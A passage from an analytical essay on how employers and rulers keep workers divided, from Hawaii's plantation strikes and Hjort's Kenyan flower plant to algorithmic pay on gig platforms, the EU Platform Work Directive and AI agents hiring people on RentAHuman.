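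Japanese and Filipino workers organized separately, but in December 1919 the Federation of Japanese Labor and Pablo Manlapit's Filipino Labor Union sent the planters similar demands: $1.25 a day instead of 77 cents, an eight-hour day, double pay for overtime and paid maternity leave. The planters refused. The Filipinos walked out on January 19, 1920, before the Japanese were ready, and Manlapit urged the Japanese to fight "shoulder to shoulder" with them (Discover Nikkei, *Plantation Strike of 1920*). Japanese newspapers, including the *Shimpo*, supported joint action. By the end of February, the two unions had about 8,300 people on strike, or 77 percent of Oahu's plantation workers.

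The planters' association called the strike an attempt by Japan to gain control of the sugar industry. The main English-language newspapers repeated the claim and described the Filipinos as tools of the Japanese. This gave white residents a reason to oppose the strike and Filipinos a reason to resent their allies. At one point Manlapit fell out with the Japanese leaders and told his members to return to work. Many refused, and five days later he withdrew the order. Rumors spread that the planters had offered him $25,000 and that he had held out for $50,000. Nobody substantiated them, but with two unions and two leaders, even a false report of an offer to one side could do damage.

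The planters again evicted the strikers, more than 12,000 people counting their families, during an influenza epidemic. They also hired strikebreakers, including newly arrived Filipinos. Workers on the other islands again stayed on the job and contributed money, and the Japanese federation raised $681,499, about 16 times as much as strikers' supporters had given in 1909. The strike still ended around July 1 without any concessions. Soon afterward the planters raised wages, as they had in 1909, and the University of Hawaii's account says they also stopped paying different rates by race.

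In June someone dynamited part of Sakamaki's house while his family slept, though nobody was hurt. The territorial government charged the Japanese strike leaders with conspiracy. Duus considers the charges trumped up.

### Proving one's loyalty

The alliance did not last. The Library of Congress's *Hawaii* calls the organization that came out of the 1920 strike the islands' first multiethnic labor union, but Japanese workers stayed out of the labor movement for most of the next two decades. Filipinos struck alone on Kauai in 1924, when police shot 16 strikers dead and four policemen also died (Jung, *Symbolic and Physical Violence*). Filipino workers on Maui struck in 1937 and won a 15 percent raise but no written contract.

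Jung thinks the accusation of disloyalty was probably the main reason the Japanese withdrew. People born in Hawaii to Japanese parents were American citizens, and the number of registered Japanese voters rose from 658 in 1920 to 27,107 in 1940. Their neighbors and the press watched them for signs that they were working for Japan, and joining a strike would have looked like one. Most other people in Hawaii looked down on Filipinos as primitive and fit only for cheap labor.

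The Depression set Japanese and Filipino workers further apart. Between March 1932 and April 1933, the planters' association sent 7,421 Filipinos back to the Philippines. At the same time, it hired citizens, many of them Japanese, and promoted them faster. The *Hawaii Hochi*, a newspaper that claimed to speak for Japanese workers, complained that Filipinos took citizens' jobs by working for less. The planters had given citizens jobs and promotions to protect, and the newspaper's argument against Filipinos served the planters' interests.

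The policy left the planters with more workers who could vote and couldn't be deported, which they probably didn't intend. Filipinos had been 70 percent of the sugar workforce in 1932, but an American law of 1934 cut off most immigration from the Philippines. The planters therefore hired still more citizens, whose share of the workforce rose from 16 percent in 1930 to 31 percent in 1936.

### One union, 79 days

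The International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), based on the docks of the West Coast, grew from about 900 members in Hawaii in 1944 to 28,000 two years later. About 26,000 sugar workers went on strike on September 1, 1946. With their families, they numbered 76,000.

The union deliberately chose leaders from every group, and printed its bulletins, ballots and contracts in the workers' own languages. *Interracial Coalitions and the Hawaiian Sugar Strike of 1946* (Tropics of Meta) describes community kitchens that served Japanese, Filipino and Portuguese food. Local farmers gave meat and vegetables in return for repairs and cleaning. Every member had a job, such as picketing, cooking or printing the news, so people from different camps had reasons to meet each day.

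The planters expected the strike and, as they had before, brought in new workers, this time more than 6,000 from the Philippines. But organizers from an allied seamen's union, the Marine Cooks and Stewards, signed the newcomers up for the strikers' union during the voyage, and many of them landed wearing union buttons. In earlier decades, new arrivals had usually first heard about a strike from the employers who were paying them to break it. Even if all 6,000 had gone to work, they would have replaced fewer than a quarter of the strikers.

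| | 1909 | 1920 | 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikers | About 7,000 Japanese | About 8,300, mostly Japanese and Filipino | About 26,000 of all nationalities |
| Organization | One Japanese association | Separate Japanese and Filipino unions | One union for everyone |
| Plantations stopped | Several on Oahu | Most on Oahu | 33 of 34 across the islands |
| Length | About 3 months | More than 5 months | 79 days |
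| Estimated cost to planters | $2 million | $12 million | No comparable figure |
| Result | No agreement, but raises within months | No agreement, but raises within months | A contract worth about $10.5 million in wages and benefits |

The 1946 settlement required planters to pay cash wages in place of free housing and services, which made it harder for managers to hand out those benefits as favors. It also set up a formal grievance procedure, banned discrimination and stopped planters from importing foreign contract labor.

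### What had changed?

One simple explanation is that workers finally noticed they had the same interests. They had noticed in 1920, when both unions made almost the same demands. Another is that the better-paid groups no longer had an advantage to defend. Jung rejects this because jobs were still sharply divided by race when the ILWU began its main campaign in 1944. His figures for Olaa show how little had changed there:

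| Share of each group in salaried "skilled" jobs, including management | 1929 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|
| Haole | 100% | 97% |
| Portuguese | 24% | 36% |
| Japanese | 3% | 9% |
| Filipino | 0.3% | 2% |

But pay differences may have mattered less than before. In 1909 a Portuguese field worker earned 25 percent more than a Japanese one for the same work. In 1939 the gap in average earnings among non-salaried male sugar workers was about 10 percent, and the Japanese earned about 9 percent more than the Filipinos. These workers had less to lose from a common wage demand than their parents would have.

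Jung attributes the strategy's failure to the war and to how the ILWU dealt with race. Japanese Americans from Hawaii served and died in large numbers, which made it hard to call Japanese strikers disloyal afterward. The union kept any one group from monopolizing the leadership, made the planters' discrimination a main grievance, and defended Filipinos who weren't citizens. Jung disputes the usual view that the union persuaded workers to forget race and think only about class. In *Interracialism* (2003), he argues that workers came to see racial equality as part of the same struggle as their wages.

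The second part convincingly explains how the union held together. The war's effect is harder to assess, because dockworkers had begun to unite before it. In the 1930s Harry Kamoku, a longshoreman of Chinese and Hawaiian descent, built a union in the port of Hilo that welcomed every group. In 1938 police fired on more than 200 unionists demonstrating there, wounding 50 people. Longshoremen won their first written contract in June 1941, six months before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

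The Wagner Act of 1935 protected the right of most American workers, including dockworkers, to form unions, but it excluded farm laborers. A territorial law gave Hawaii's field workers similar rights in 1945. Before that, a planter could treat almost any organizer as a trespasser. The *Report of Elwyn J. Eagen on the Hawaiian Islands*, written for the National Labor Relations Board, attributed the lack of labor trouble to "subjugation of the laboring classes" rather than contentment. Police, evictions and blacklists might well have defeated the early strikes even if all the workers had belonged to one union.

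The new laws also gave unions a practical reason to recruit everyone, because a union that won a majority vote could bargain for the whole workforce. In Jung's 1944 figures for Olaa, about 52 percent of unsalaried workers were Filipino and 44 percent were Japanese. A purely Japanese union would have lost an election there, and a purely Filipino one would have needed almost every Filipino vote to win. In 1929, when Filipinos outnumbered the Japanese at Olaa by two to one, they needed Japanese votes much less.

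The number of plantations on strike also mattered. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in 1939 that Hawaii's big companies were so closely linked that they could pool their resources to fight a strike in any industry (quoted by ILWU Local 142). Even united strikers could not overcome this by striking on only one island. In 1946 almost no plantation was earning money to support the others, and dockworkers in Hawaii and on the mainland refused to move sugar and supplies.

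It also helped that by the 1940s many workers had grown up in Hawaii and spoke English or the local creole, which had developed on the plantations much as a common language had on St Kitts. Because so many things changed within about ten years, we can't tell from the Hawaiian case which change was essential. The law, the end of easy immigration and a strike across all the islands explain why the workers could win, while Jung's account helps explain why they were willing to organize in a single union.

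### Employers who mixed workers elsewhere

Mainland employers had the same idea. In 1875 a superintendent at one of Andrew Carnegie's steelworks wrote that Germans, Irish, Swedes and young Americans from the country, "judiciously mixed", made the most tractable workforce. The labor economist John Commons, in *Races and Immigrants in America* (1907), thought employers' only original method of disciplining labor was "playing one race against the other". He later recalled visiting a Chicago meatpacking company's hiring office in 1904 and seeing only Swedes waiting. The employment agent told him that the company had hired Slovaks the week before and kept changing nationalities to stop workers from getting together. Commons published this story about thirty years after the visit, so the details may not be exact. These few remarks also don't show how common the practice was or whether it worked.

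The best modern evidence comes from Ferguson's *Racial Diversity and Union Organizing in the United States, 1999–2008* (2016). He matched government records of nearly 7,000 attempts to form a union with surveys showing employees' race and ethnicity. Attempts in more diverse workplaces succeeded less often.

Ferguson found little evidence that workers in diverse workplaces were less willing to vote for a union, as they might be if workers of different backgrounds distrusted each other. The difference arose earlier, because organizers in these workplaces were more likely to give up before an election. Employers there were also more likely to face charges of unfair labor practices, such as threatening or firing union supporters. The pattern remained when he accounted for differences between industries, unions and regions.

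This suggests that employers resist harder where the workforce is diverse, or that their resistance is more effective there. It doesn't rule out distrust, because organizers usually count their supporters before deciding whether to go on, and they may abandon the workplaces where groups distrust each other most. The votes that do take place would then look normal. A charge is also only an accusation, and unions may file more of them in some workplaces than in others.

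A workplace's surroundings may matter too. Armstrong, Floren and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of racial diversity and firm size on union voting behavior*, studied union votes in Alabama from 1986 to 2017 and found that the racial makeup of the surrounding county influenced the union's chance of winning. Workers, like the Indian soldiers, bring loyalties and suspicions from home that an employer can do little to control.

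In April 2020 Business Insider reported that Whole Foods, the grocery chain owned by Amazon, was scoring its 510 stores by their risk of unionizing. According to Computer Weekly's *Amazon’s Whole Foods uses heat mapping to track unionisation efforts*, the scores used more than two dozen measures, including staff turnover, "loyalty" and calls to a tip line. One was a "diversity index". Documents in the Business Insider report, as quoted by Moguldom, linked higher risk to lower diversity, lower pay, higher sales and more injury claims.

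Whole Foods said the map helped it direct resources to stores at risk. The reports don't show that it changed its hiring to make stores more diverse, as the Chicago meatpackers apparently did. The company may also have misread its own figures. If the less diverse stores also had lower pay and more injuries, their employees could have wanted a union for those reasons, and a more diverse staff would have had the same complaints.

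## What does division cost a ruler who needs the work?

To keep their workers divided, Hawaii's planters paid some nationalities higher wages and paid for more expensive passages from Europe. Division can also leave a ruler with less to take, because people who fight or distrust each other produce less. This is the main objection to divide and rule, and it matters most for rulers who can't do without their subordinates' work.

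### A larger share of a smaller harvest

Kenkel (2023) models this objection in *Social Conflict and the Predatory State*. A ruler faces several identical groups with equal shares of a fixed amount of labor. He announces a tax rate, and each group then divides its labor among producing, resisting him and fighting the other groups. Everything they produce goes into a common pot. Resistance reduces how much the ruler collects from the pot, which helps every group, including those that didn't resist. The groups fight over the rest, and those that put more labor into fighting get more of it.

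The appendix to *Social Conflict and the Predatory State* includes a simple version of the model with exact formulas. Suppose two groups have 1 unit of labor between them, which could produce 1 unit of output or stop the ruler from collecting anything if they spent it all on resistance. Each group will spend 0.25 on producing and 0.25 on fighting, for a total output of 0.5. If one group moved 0.01 from fighting to producing, total output would grow by 2 percent, but its share would shrink by about 2 percent, so it would gain nothing.

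The ruler can tax these two groups at up to two thirds before they resist. At that rate, moving 0.01 from producing to resisting would increase the part of the pot he leaves them by 2 percent but shrink the whole pot by 2 percent. In general, *N* groups produce a total of 1/*N*, the highest tax they accept is *N*/(*N* + 1), and the ruler gets 1/(*N* + 1).

| Number of groups | Labor spent on production | Highest tax without resistance | Ruler's income from labor | Ruler's income from a mine worth 1 |
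|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 25% | 80% | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 10% | 91% | 0.09 | 0.90 |

A ruler whose people are divided into ten groups takes almost everything they produce, but they produce so little that he would be more than five times as well off if they were united.

The last column describes a ruler who lives off a mine that needs none of his subjects' labor. His subjects can only resist him or fight each other over what he leaves. A united people would put all its labor into resistance and keep the whole income from the mine. Division distracts people from resisting, and the ruler loses nothing because they weren't producing anything for him. Kenkel finds that division still helps such a ruler if the groups can also do side work that he can't tax.

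Duck of Minerva, a blog on international relations, summarized an early version of the model, in which the loss of output always outweighed the ruler's larger share except in places with rich natural resources and unproductive people. *Essays on conflict and diplomacy* (Kenkel 2014) similarly concluded that a ruler would rather govern a unified society, all else equal. The published version limits this conclusion to rulers who live off labor and gives the exception equal weight. In that version, only states that live off resources gain from divide and rule.

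Many rulers have both kinds of income. In the appendix's formulas for this case, a little division lowers the ruler's income, but enough of it may leave him with more than he gets from a united people. With a mine worth 0.25, he gets 0.56 from a united people, 0.38 from two groups and 0.20 from five. Dividing them further raises his income again, but never above 0.25. If the mine is worth 1, as much as everything his subjects could produce, he gets 0.67 from a united people, 0.50 from two groups and 0.75 from four.

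### What the lost output buys

In Kenkel's model, resistance can reduce the ruler's income but never remove him from power. The model therefore leaves out protection against overthrow, which was a large part of what a planter or colonial governor hoped to gain from dividing people. Suppose a ruler earns 0.50 a year from a united people and 0.33 from two hostile groups, and values each year's income 5 percent less than the previous year's. If a united people might overthrow him and a divided one never would, he should prefer division once the risk of overthrow is above about 2.6 percent a year. A planter who remembered a recent revolt could easily have thought the risk was higher.

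The same omission helps explain why Kenkel disagrees with Acemoglu and colleagues about unequal treatment. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model of the miners and the farmers, the ruler survives because he can bribe one group at the other's expense. In Kenkel's model, a ruler gains nothing by taxing one of two identical groups more heavily. The more heavily taxed group produces less and puts more effort into resisting and fighting. The other group also has less reason to produce, and it ends up no better off than the first. But neither group in Kenkel's model can propose to overthrow the ruler, so he never needs to buy anyone's loyalty.

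Alder and Wang (2014), in *Divide and Rule*, also give a reason for rulers to accept economic losses. In their theory, groups learn to trust each other by trading. A political elite may start a conflict to interrupt this trade, because groups that trust each other would threaten its power.

Kenkel also assumes that every additional group means more fighting. In practice, a ruler can often keep people apart without giving them anything to fight over. Hawaii's separate camps made it harder for workers to organize together, but people from different camps could still cut the same cane. Some separation reduces output, for example if workers can't understand instructions, but much less than fighting does in the model, where it takes up half or more of the groups' labor.

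### Old quarrels and new ones

A ruler may benefit from exploiting a division that he wouldn't have created. In the early version of Kenkel's model, a ruler whose subjects were already divided did best to turn them against one another, though he would have preferred a united people. Kenkel therefore called divide and conquer a second-best strategy. A reader of Duck of Minerva objected that uniting people makes sense only if the ruler expects them to be loyal, because otherwise unity makes them better able to resist.

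Rulers can also profit from an old quarrel while keeping the peace. *A Rent-Seeking Perspective on Imperial Peace* (Dasgupta 2024) models two groups that want both money and a state that favors their own religion or language. A third contestant, such as a colonial elite, wants only money and promises a policy halfway between what the two groups want. Each group would rather lose to this outsider than to its rival, so it fights less hard. The more the groups care about religion or language relative to money, the more the outsider can take and the less fighting there is.

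This works only if the groups already dislike each other's aims. If all three contestants wanted only money, the outsider's arrival would increase the fighting. Dasgupta quotes the Indian politician Maulana Mohammed Ali, who told the British in 1930, "We divide and you rule." Ali thought British rule depended on a division that Indians themselves maintained and could end.

Dasgupta also cites an older example of a ruler who kept the peace for money. The fourteenth-century traveler Ibn Battuta reported that about 4,000 Muslim merchants lived near the Hindu town of Mangalore, in southern India. War often broke out between them and the townspeople, but the king made peace "because he needs the merchants".

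### Machiavelli on Pistoia

Machiavelli thought divide and rule was a poor way to govern a city, although he is associated with the maxim. In chapter 20 of *The Prince*, he recalls an old Florentine saying that one should hold Pistoia by factions and Pisa by fortresses. He allows that encouraging factions may have worked when the Italian powers balanced one another. But he argues that if an enemy attacks a divided city, the weaker faction will join the attacker and the stronger one won't be able to hold out alone.

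Machiavelli's example is Venice, which encouraged factions in its subject cities but kept them from shedding blood. This seemed to work until 1509, when Venice lost a major battle at Agnadello and some of these cities turned against it. He concluded that a prince who relies on factions is weak, and that the method is useful only in peacetime.

In the *Discourses* (book III, chapter 27), Machiavelli says that a ruler can't keep the friendship of both factions, so one of them will always look for outside help. The quarrel can also spread to the rulers. Pistoia's factions looked for friends in Florence, and the Florentines began to quarrel over which side to support.

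Machiavelli worried that division would lose a ruler cities in war, whereas in Kenkel's model it loses him income every year. One of Kenkel's extensions connects the two arguments by having several groups face an invader. Each group chooses how much labor to spend on resisting the invader and how much on competing to govern if the invasion fails. With more groups, each has less chance of governing and so less reason to help with the defense, which makes the invader more likely to win. Division therefore helps a conqueror during the invasion, but if he lives off the people's labor once in power, he has reason to want them united.

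Machiavelli warns in book II, chapter 25 of the *Discourses* that attacking a city because it is divided can unite its people. The people of Veii attacked Rome for this reason, and the quarreling Romans united and defeated them.

### Roses in Kenya

Hjort's *Ethnic Divisions and Production in Firms* provides evidence of what an employer loses through hostility among workers. It stud  924 people who packed flowers at a Kenyan plant in 2007 and 2008. Just under half were Kikuyu or from tribes politically allied with them, and the rest were from a rival bloc led by the Luo.

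The workers were in teams of three. A supplier sorted roses and passed them to two processors, who tied them into bunches. For each finished rose, the processor earned twice as much as the supplier. A supplier who held back a rose therefore lost pay, but the processor lost twice as much.

Supervisors filled the empty places each morning with workers coming back from leave, in the order they arrived, so assignment was nearly random. Random assignment would have produced 25.5 percent of teams from a single bloc, and the actual figure in 2007 was 25.6 percent. Hjort could therefore compare different kinds of team without worrying that managers had put the best workers in some of them.

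In 2007, teams with one processor from the supplier's rival bloc produced 5 percent less than teams from a single bloc, and teams with two produced 8 percent less. Suppliers were giving up some of their own pay to reduce the pay of people from the rival bloc. Suppliers with one processor from each bloc also favored the one from their own. Compared with processors in single-bloc teams, the favored processor finished 7 percent more and the other 18 percent less.

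About half the teams had one processor from the other bloc and a quarter had two, so the plant produced roughly 4 percent less than it could have with single-bloc teams. The managers don't seem to have noticed during the first year.

After the disputed presidential election of December 2007, Kikuyu and Luo fought each other in many parts of Kenya. The plant stayed open, but the output gap between mixed and single-bloc teams nearly doubled. Processors from the supplier's own bloc produced more than before in mixed teams, so general disruption can't explain the change. The gap didn't shrink in the nine months after the violence ended. The change in behavior was especially strong among young workers.

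Six weeks into the conflict, the plant began paying both processors according to their combined output. A supplier could no longer make one earn more than the other, and the 30 percent gap between favored and unfavored processors disappeared. Output rose in teams with one processor from each bloc, and in the plant as a whole. It fell slightly in the other teams, probably because each processor could now rely on the other's work. Even under team pay, suppliers could shortchange teams whose processors both came from the rival bloc, and those teams still produced 16 percent less than single-bloc teams.

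Hjort's account gives no sign that anyone at the plant was trying to divide the workers, but the results suggest which kinds of division an employer can use without losing output. Mutually hostile workers produced less when they depended on each other for materials, and sorting them into separate teams would have avoided that loss. An employer who wanted to prevent a strike could therefore keep the two blocs apart and get more roses as well. The workers' hostility didn't leave them powerless, since the flexible leave system was partly a response to their union's demands.

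Open violence is far more expensive. The plant's workers lived on the farm, behind a gate, and kept coming to work. At other flower firms in the areas with violence, more than half of the workers stayed away and exports fell by 38 percent, according to *The Effect of Ethnic Violence on an Export-Oriented Industry*. Those who came worked overtime, which helped push up operating costs by about 16 percent. In *Guns and Roses*, a later version of the same research, Ksoll, Macchiavello and Morjaria (2016) estimate that the average firm made a loss during the violence.

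### Which methods can a ruler afford?

A ruler who lives off people's work should prefer methods that keep them from uniting but let them keep working. He can house them separately, restrict communication between groups, promote a few people, and make offers to some but not others. If some groups already dislike each other, he can put them in separate teams and judge their quarrels. He has good reason to stop them from fighting, because violence would hurt him far more than the distrust he is using. Hawaii's planters and the British in India mostly used such methods.

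A ruler with income from mines or oil can tolerate more disorder. In *Beyond divide and rule*, De Luca, Sekeris and Vargas argue that weak rulers may let ethnic groups fight a civil war, especially in countries rich in natural resources. Fighting takes people away from productive work but does less damage to income from resources. Mobutu, who could draw on minerals and foreign aid, survived for decades while his state decayed, whereas a sugar planter who let his estate decay in the same way would have been ruined.

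Whether a ruler will accept the output lost to division depends on more than the source of his income. Even if he lives entirely off labor, he may accept a large loss if he thinks a united workforce would overthrow him. A ruler who depends only slightly on labor may barely notice the loss. Hjort suggests that the flower plant's managers paid little attention to the packing halls because wages were a small part of a flower farm's costs.

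## Does software that manages workers already keep them apart?

Companies that run ride-hailing and delivery apps have several ways to keep workers apart without interrupting the work, whether or not they adopted them for that purpose. They rely on algorithmic management, in which software assigns jobs, sets pay, and rates and disciplines workers. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that about 43 million people in the European Union work through apps. Algorithmic management began with ride-hailing and meal delivery and has spread to cleaning, care work and translation.

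An Uber driver usually gets one offer at a time and has a few seconds to accept it. If the driver declines, the software offers the trip to someone else. Passengers rate the driver, and the company can close the driver's account over a low rating or suspected fraud. On online task platforms, where people label images or check text, clients often have more of this power. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) describes clients who set the pay, award bonuses and reject finished work in seemingly arbitrary ways.

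Most of these workers don't share a workplace. Hawaii's cane cutters lived in separate camps but knew whom they worked with, while a driver who turns down a trip may never meet the person who takes it.

### Different pay for the same trip

In *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, Dubal (2023) used the title's term for paying individuals different hourly wages for broadly similar work, based on data such as location, demand and past behavior. The definition covers how companies allocate jobs as well as how they price them, because a driver who waits longer between trips earns less per hour. Dubal drew on several years of fieldwork among on-demand workers who were trying to organize, and argued that companies use the practice to control workers as well as to save money. A company can pay each worker to behave as it wants, perhaps for as little as that worker will accept.

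If Dubal is right, these companies make selective offers to everyone, all day. An owner who wants to bribe ten operators has to guess what each would accept, but a company with years of records of which trips a driver took and refused could guess much better.

There is less direct evidence that pay depends on the person. WFDD (2023) carried a report about two brothers who opened their Uber apps in the same room. They saw nearly identical jobs, but Uber offered one of them slightly more. This comparison can't show why the offers differed, and Uber has denied basing drivers' fares on their personal histories.

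The best recent data come from Britain. Uber used to pay drivers there by distance and time, minus a fixed commission of 20 and later 25 percent. In February 2023 it began introducing "dynamic pricing", which varies the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately, partly for reasons Uber doesn't disclose. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied the change in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, analyzing more than 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers between 2016 and 2024. They worked with Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit that helps drivers demand their data from platforms.

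| | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's hourly pay, counting waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Driver's hourly pay, not counting waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's mean cut of the fare | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's median cut of the fare | 25% | 29% |
| What Uber kept per hour of driving passengers | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after. They are adjusted for inflation but not for drivers' costs, such as fuel. The last row compares 2020 to early 2022 with March 2023 to October 2024. Prices rose sharply between those periods, so if that row isn't adjusted for inflation, the real increase was smaller.

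Uber had said that its cut was stable when averaged over a week, and the mean supports this. But it now takes a larger percentage of the fare on expensive trips. Suppose one passenger pays £10 and another £40. If Uber takes 25 percent of each fare, it gets £12.50. If it takes 10 percent of the first and 40 percent of the second, its average cut is still 25 percent, but it gets £17.

The effect on individual drivers matters more for their joint leverage. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. The two groups had earned similar amounts before. Hours and experience didn't explain the difference, though the drivers who earned more tended to accept more of the trips they were offered. Most drivers therefore had a reason to oppose the new system, but about one in five may have had a reason to keep it. Nobody could easily tell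 which group a colleague was in.

These 258 drivers are a small, self-selected sample of Uber's roughly 100,000 in the UK. The number of drivers and the demand for rides may also have changed over the same period, so the study can't isolate the effect of dynamic pricing.

One of its results also suggests a limit on how much pay could be tailored to each driver. Binns and colleagues trained statistical models to predict the pay for a trip from more than 60 facts about it, such as its length and the time of day. A model trained on 2022 data was useless for 2023, when the pricing changed, but one trained on 2023 data explained 89 percent of the variation in 2024 pay. Pay for a trip therefore seems to depend mostly on the trip itself. The remaining variation could still include small personal adjustments, and the result doesn't show whether the software gives some drivers better trips than others.

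### Spare drivers and hidden rules

In most months from 2023 on, the drivers in the British study spent more time waiting for a job than carrying passengers. Uber doesn't pay for waiting, so it can add drivers at little cost. If ten drivers are logged in and there is work for nine, only two need to log off before a passenger has to wait. If there is work for only five, six must log off. Recruiting more drivers therefore raises the number who must join a strike for it to disrupt service, even if the company only wants passengers to get their cars sooner.

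Hidden rules can make people afraid to refuse work. One driver, who had turned down two trips and then got no more offers, told the researchers it was natural to wonder, "Is the system trying to ignore me?" The driver couldn't tell whether it was a penalty or a quiet half hour, and so felt pressure to accept the next trip. Uber also bars drivers from asking passengers what they paid. Since the end of 2024 it has shown drivers its average cut for each week, but not for each trip.

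A company can also put another employer between itself and the workers. Amazon contracts with small delivery firms, which employ the drivers, while its own software scores the drivers' work and helps determine the firms' bonuses. Dubal cites the economist Brian Callaci, who argues that if a firm's drivers unionize, Amazon can end the contract and find another firm. In 2023 drivers at one firm in Palmdale, California, joined the Teamsters union, and Amazon's contract with the firm ended within months. Amazon said it had decided to end the contract before the drivers announced their union. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) describes a similar problem in German food delivery and supports requiring platforms to hire riders directly.

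Companies can also read what workers write to each other, as some leaders could in Cason and Mui's laboratory game. In 2020 the news site Motherboard reported that Amazon had been monitoring dozens of private Facebook groups used by its freelance delivery drivers and looking for plans to strike or protest. Amazon said one team had been collecting drivers' feedback in a way that didn't meet company standards, and that the team had stopped.

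Most of these features have ordinary business uses. An app that sends the nearest car has to make different offers to different drivers, and a company that published all its fraud checks would help people evade them. Equitable Growth's *Algorithmic wage discrimination requires policy solutions that enforce predictability* nevertheless calls labor control and wage uncertainty the companies' "core motivations" for personalized pay. Fieldwork among drivers is good evidence of how a pay system affects them but much weaker evidence of why the company built it. The public evidence on pay algorithms includes nothing as explicit as the Hawaiian planters' advice to hire several nationalities in case of strikes.

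### Logging off together

Platform workers still find each other. In 2016 Ming Yin, Mary Gray and colleagues published a map of contacts among more than 10,000 people on Amazon's task platform, Mechanical Turk. Most reported no contact with other workers, but a substantial minority formed a network, largely through online forums. Some also used Turkopticon, a browser tool that let workers rate the clients who normally rated them.

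In 2019 the television station WJLA filmed Uber and Lyft drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, who were turning off their apps together just before flights landed. The software detected a shortage of drivers and raised fares, and the drivers logged back in a minute or two later. They were waiting in the same parking lot, so they could see who was taking part, and they made up most of the supply.

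Couriers for DoorDash, an American delivery company, formed a Facebook group called #DeclineNow, whose members agreed to refuse orders that paid less than about $7. The members were scattered across the country, and other couriers could take the orders they refused. Some members said they earned more, but there is no good evidence that the group raised pay generally.

Platform workers have also won strikes. In September 2021 the Greek delivery company efood told 115 of its couriers that it would keep them only as freelancers. The other couriers could have treated this as someone else's problem, but they went on strike, and thousands of customers deleted the app or gave it one star. Within days efood offered permanent contracts to all 2,016 of its couriers. In January 2022 couriers for the Turkish company Trendyol turned down a raise of 11 percent, stopped work for a few days and won 38.8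 percent. (Annual inflation was officially about 36 percent, so much of this only kept up with prices.)

Other strikes have achieved little. In May 2019 Uber drivers in many cities logged off shortly before the company went public, but passengers could still get rides, and Uber made no major concession. Reporters and organizers probably remember victories better than defeats, so we can't infer from these cases how often strikes succeed.

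Workers have also pooled their data. In Colorado, a drivers' union and researchers built FairFare, a tool that collected records of more than 76,000 trips from 45 drivers to estimate the companies' cut. Organizers said it helped them win a 2024 state law that requires companies to disclose more about fares. In Japan, unionized IBM employees complained in 2020 that the company wouldn't explain how it used AI in decisions about raises. After a labor commission investigated, IBM agreed to tell the union which 40 categories of data it used, as Fordham Law News reports.

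As in Hawaii, much depends on the law. American platforms generally treat their workers as independent contractors, who may be breaking antitrust law if they agree with each other to refuse low fares. In 2024 Massachusetts voters gave ride-hailing drivers a right to unionize that avoids this problem. An organization that shows support from 5 percent of active drivers can also get contact details for others, which helps drivers find each other. In 2025 California passed a law giving about 800,000 drivers the right to unionize. But that right wouldn't by itself stop platforms from setting pay separately for each driver. Equitable Growth points out that Uber and Lyft could still vary pay above the legal minimum even if they had to treat drivers as employees.

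### Europe's directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, which governments adopted in October 2024, deals with several of these obstacles. Thoughts of European's *Zero for 27* (2026) explains that the law presumes a person is an employee if the facts show that a platform directs and controls their work, unless the platform can prove otherwise.

Its rules on algorithmic management also protect the genuinely self-employed. Platforms must tell workers and their representatives which automated systems they use and the main factors those systems take into account. Workers can contest significant decisions and have a person review them. A person must decide whether to suspend or close an account.

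Two other rules concern workers' ability to organize. Platforms must give workers a private way to contact each other and their representatives, and must not monitor those messages. Platforms also may not use personal data to predict whether someone will join a union or take collective action.

These rules would help most with the coordination problem, because drivers could use a private channel to find out whether others would log off too. The rules would help less with free riding. The directive does not ban paying two people differently for the same job, although it should make the difference easier to detect.

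EU countries had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only four did so, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026). Simet and Bacciarelli had counted Italy, Slovakia and Estonia the day before. The fourth seems to have been Lithuania, which *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) lists with them. About half of the other countries were debating bills at the start of December. Germany's upper house had recently had to ask the government for a draft. Unions warn that some governments plan to use the occasion to weaken existing labor laws.

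A courier generally can't enforce the directive against a private company until the country they work in passes a law implementing it, so it is too early to say whether the private channels will lead to more collective action.

### Hired by an AI agent

In February 2026 a website called RentAHuman opened, where AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) can choose people for physical jobs and pay them. It attracted workers much faster than jobs. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected every job visible on the site on February 20, when it reported 539,000 registered workers. The 303 listings offered 12,049 places and had drawn 50,953 applications, but the data suggest that clients had filled only about 295 places. Of the 37 listings marked "completed", 35 showed no worker hired.

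RentAHuman was busier by May 31, when YeckehZaare (2026) retrieved 980 of its listings for *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, but clients had canceled more than half of all the listings in the study. Two rival sites had one listing between them. In early December, RentAHuman's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, advertised more than 787,000 profiles but gave no number of finished jobs. Growth in worker numbers seems to have slowed, since JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) had reported 776,000 in July.

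People appear to give most of the instructions. In February, a third of the listings came through channels built for software, which people can also use. In May, the site labeled 676 of the 779 listings that offered real tasks as coming from a human and 72, posted under only 20 names, as coming from an agent or bot. These labels are unreliable. In February, the site had marked nearly every client "human", including all 99 whose listings came through the software channels, so workers had no reliable way to tell whether their employer was a person or software.

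People may be involved even when an agent gives out a job. Wilkins, in *Why Does Every Case of AI Hiring a Human Feel Like a ...*, describes an agent that hired a man in Mexico in March to release a lobster into the sea for $270. The agent scolded him for sending photographs instead of video, but it couldn't see either, and its anonymous operators had told it what he sent. He later complained that he hadn't been paid, while the operators said they had sent the money.

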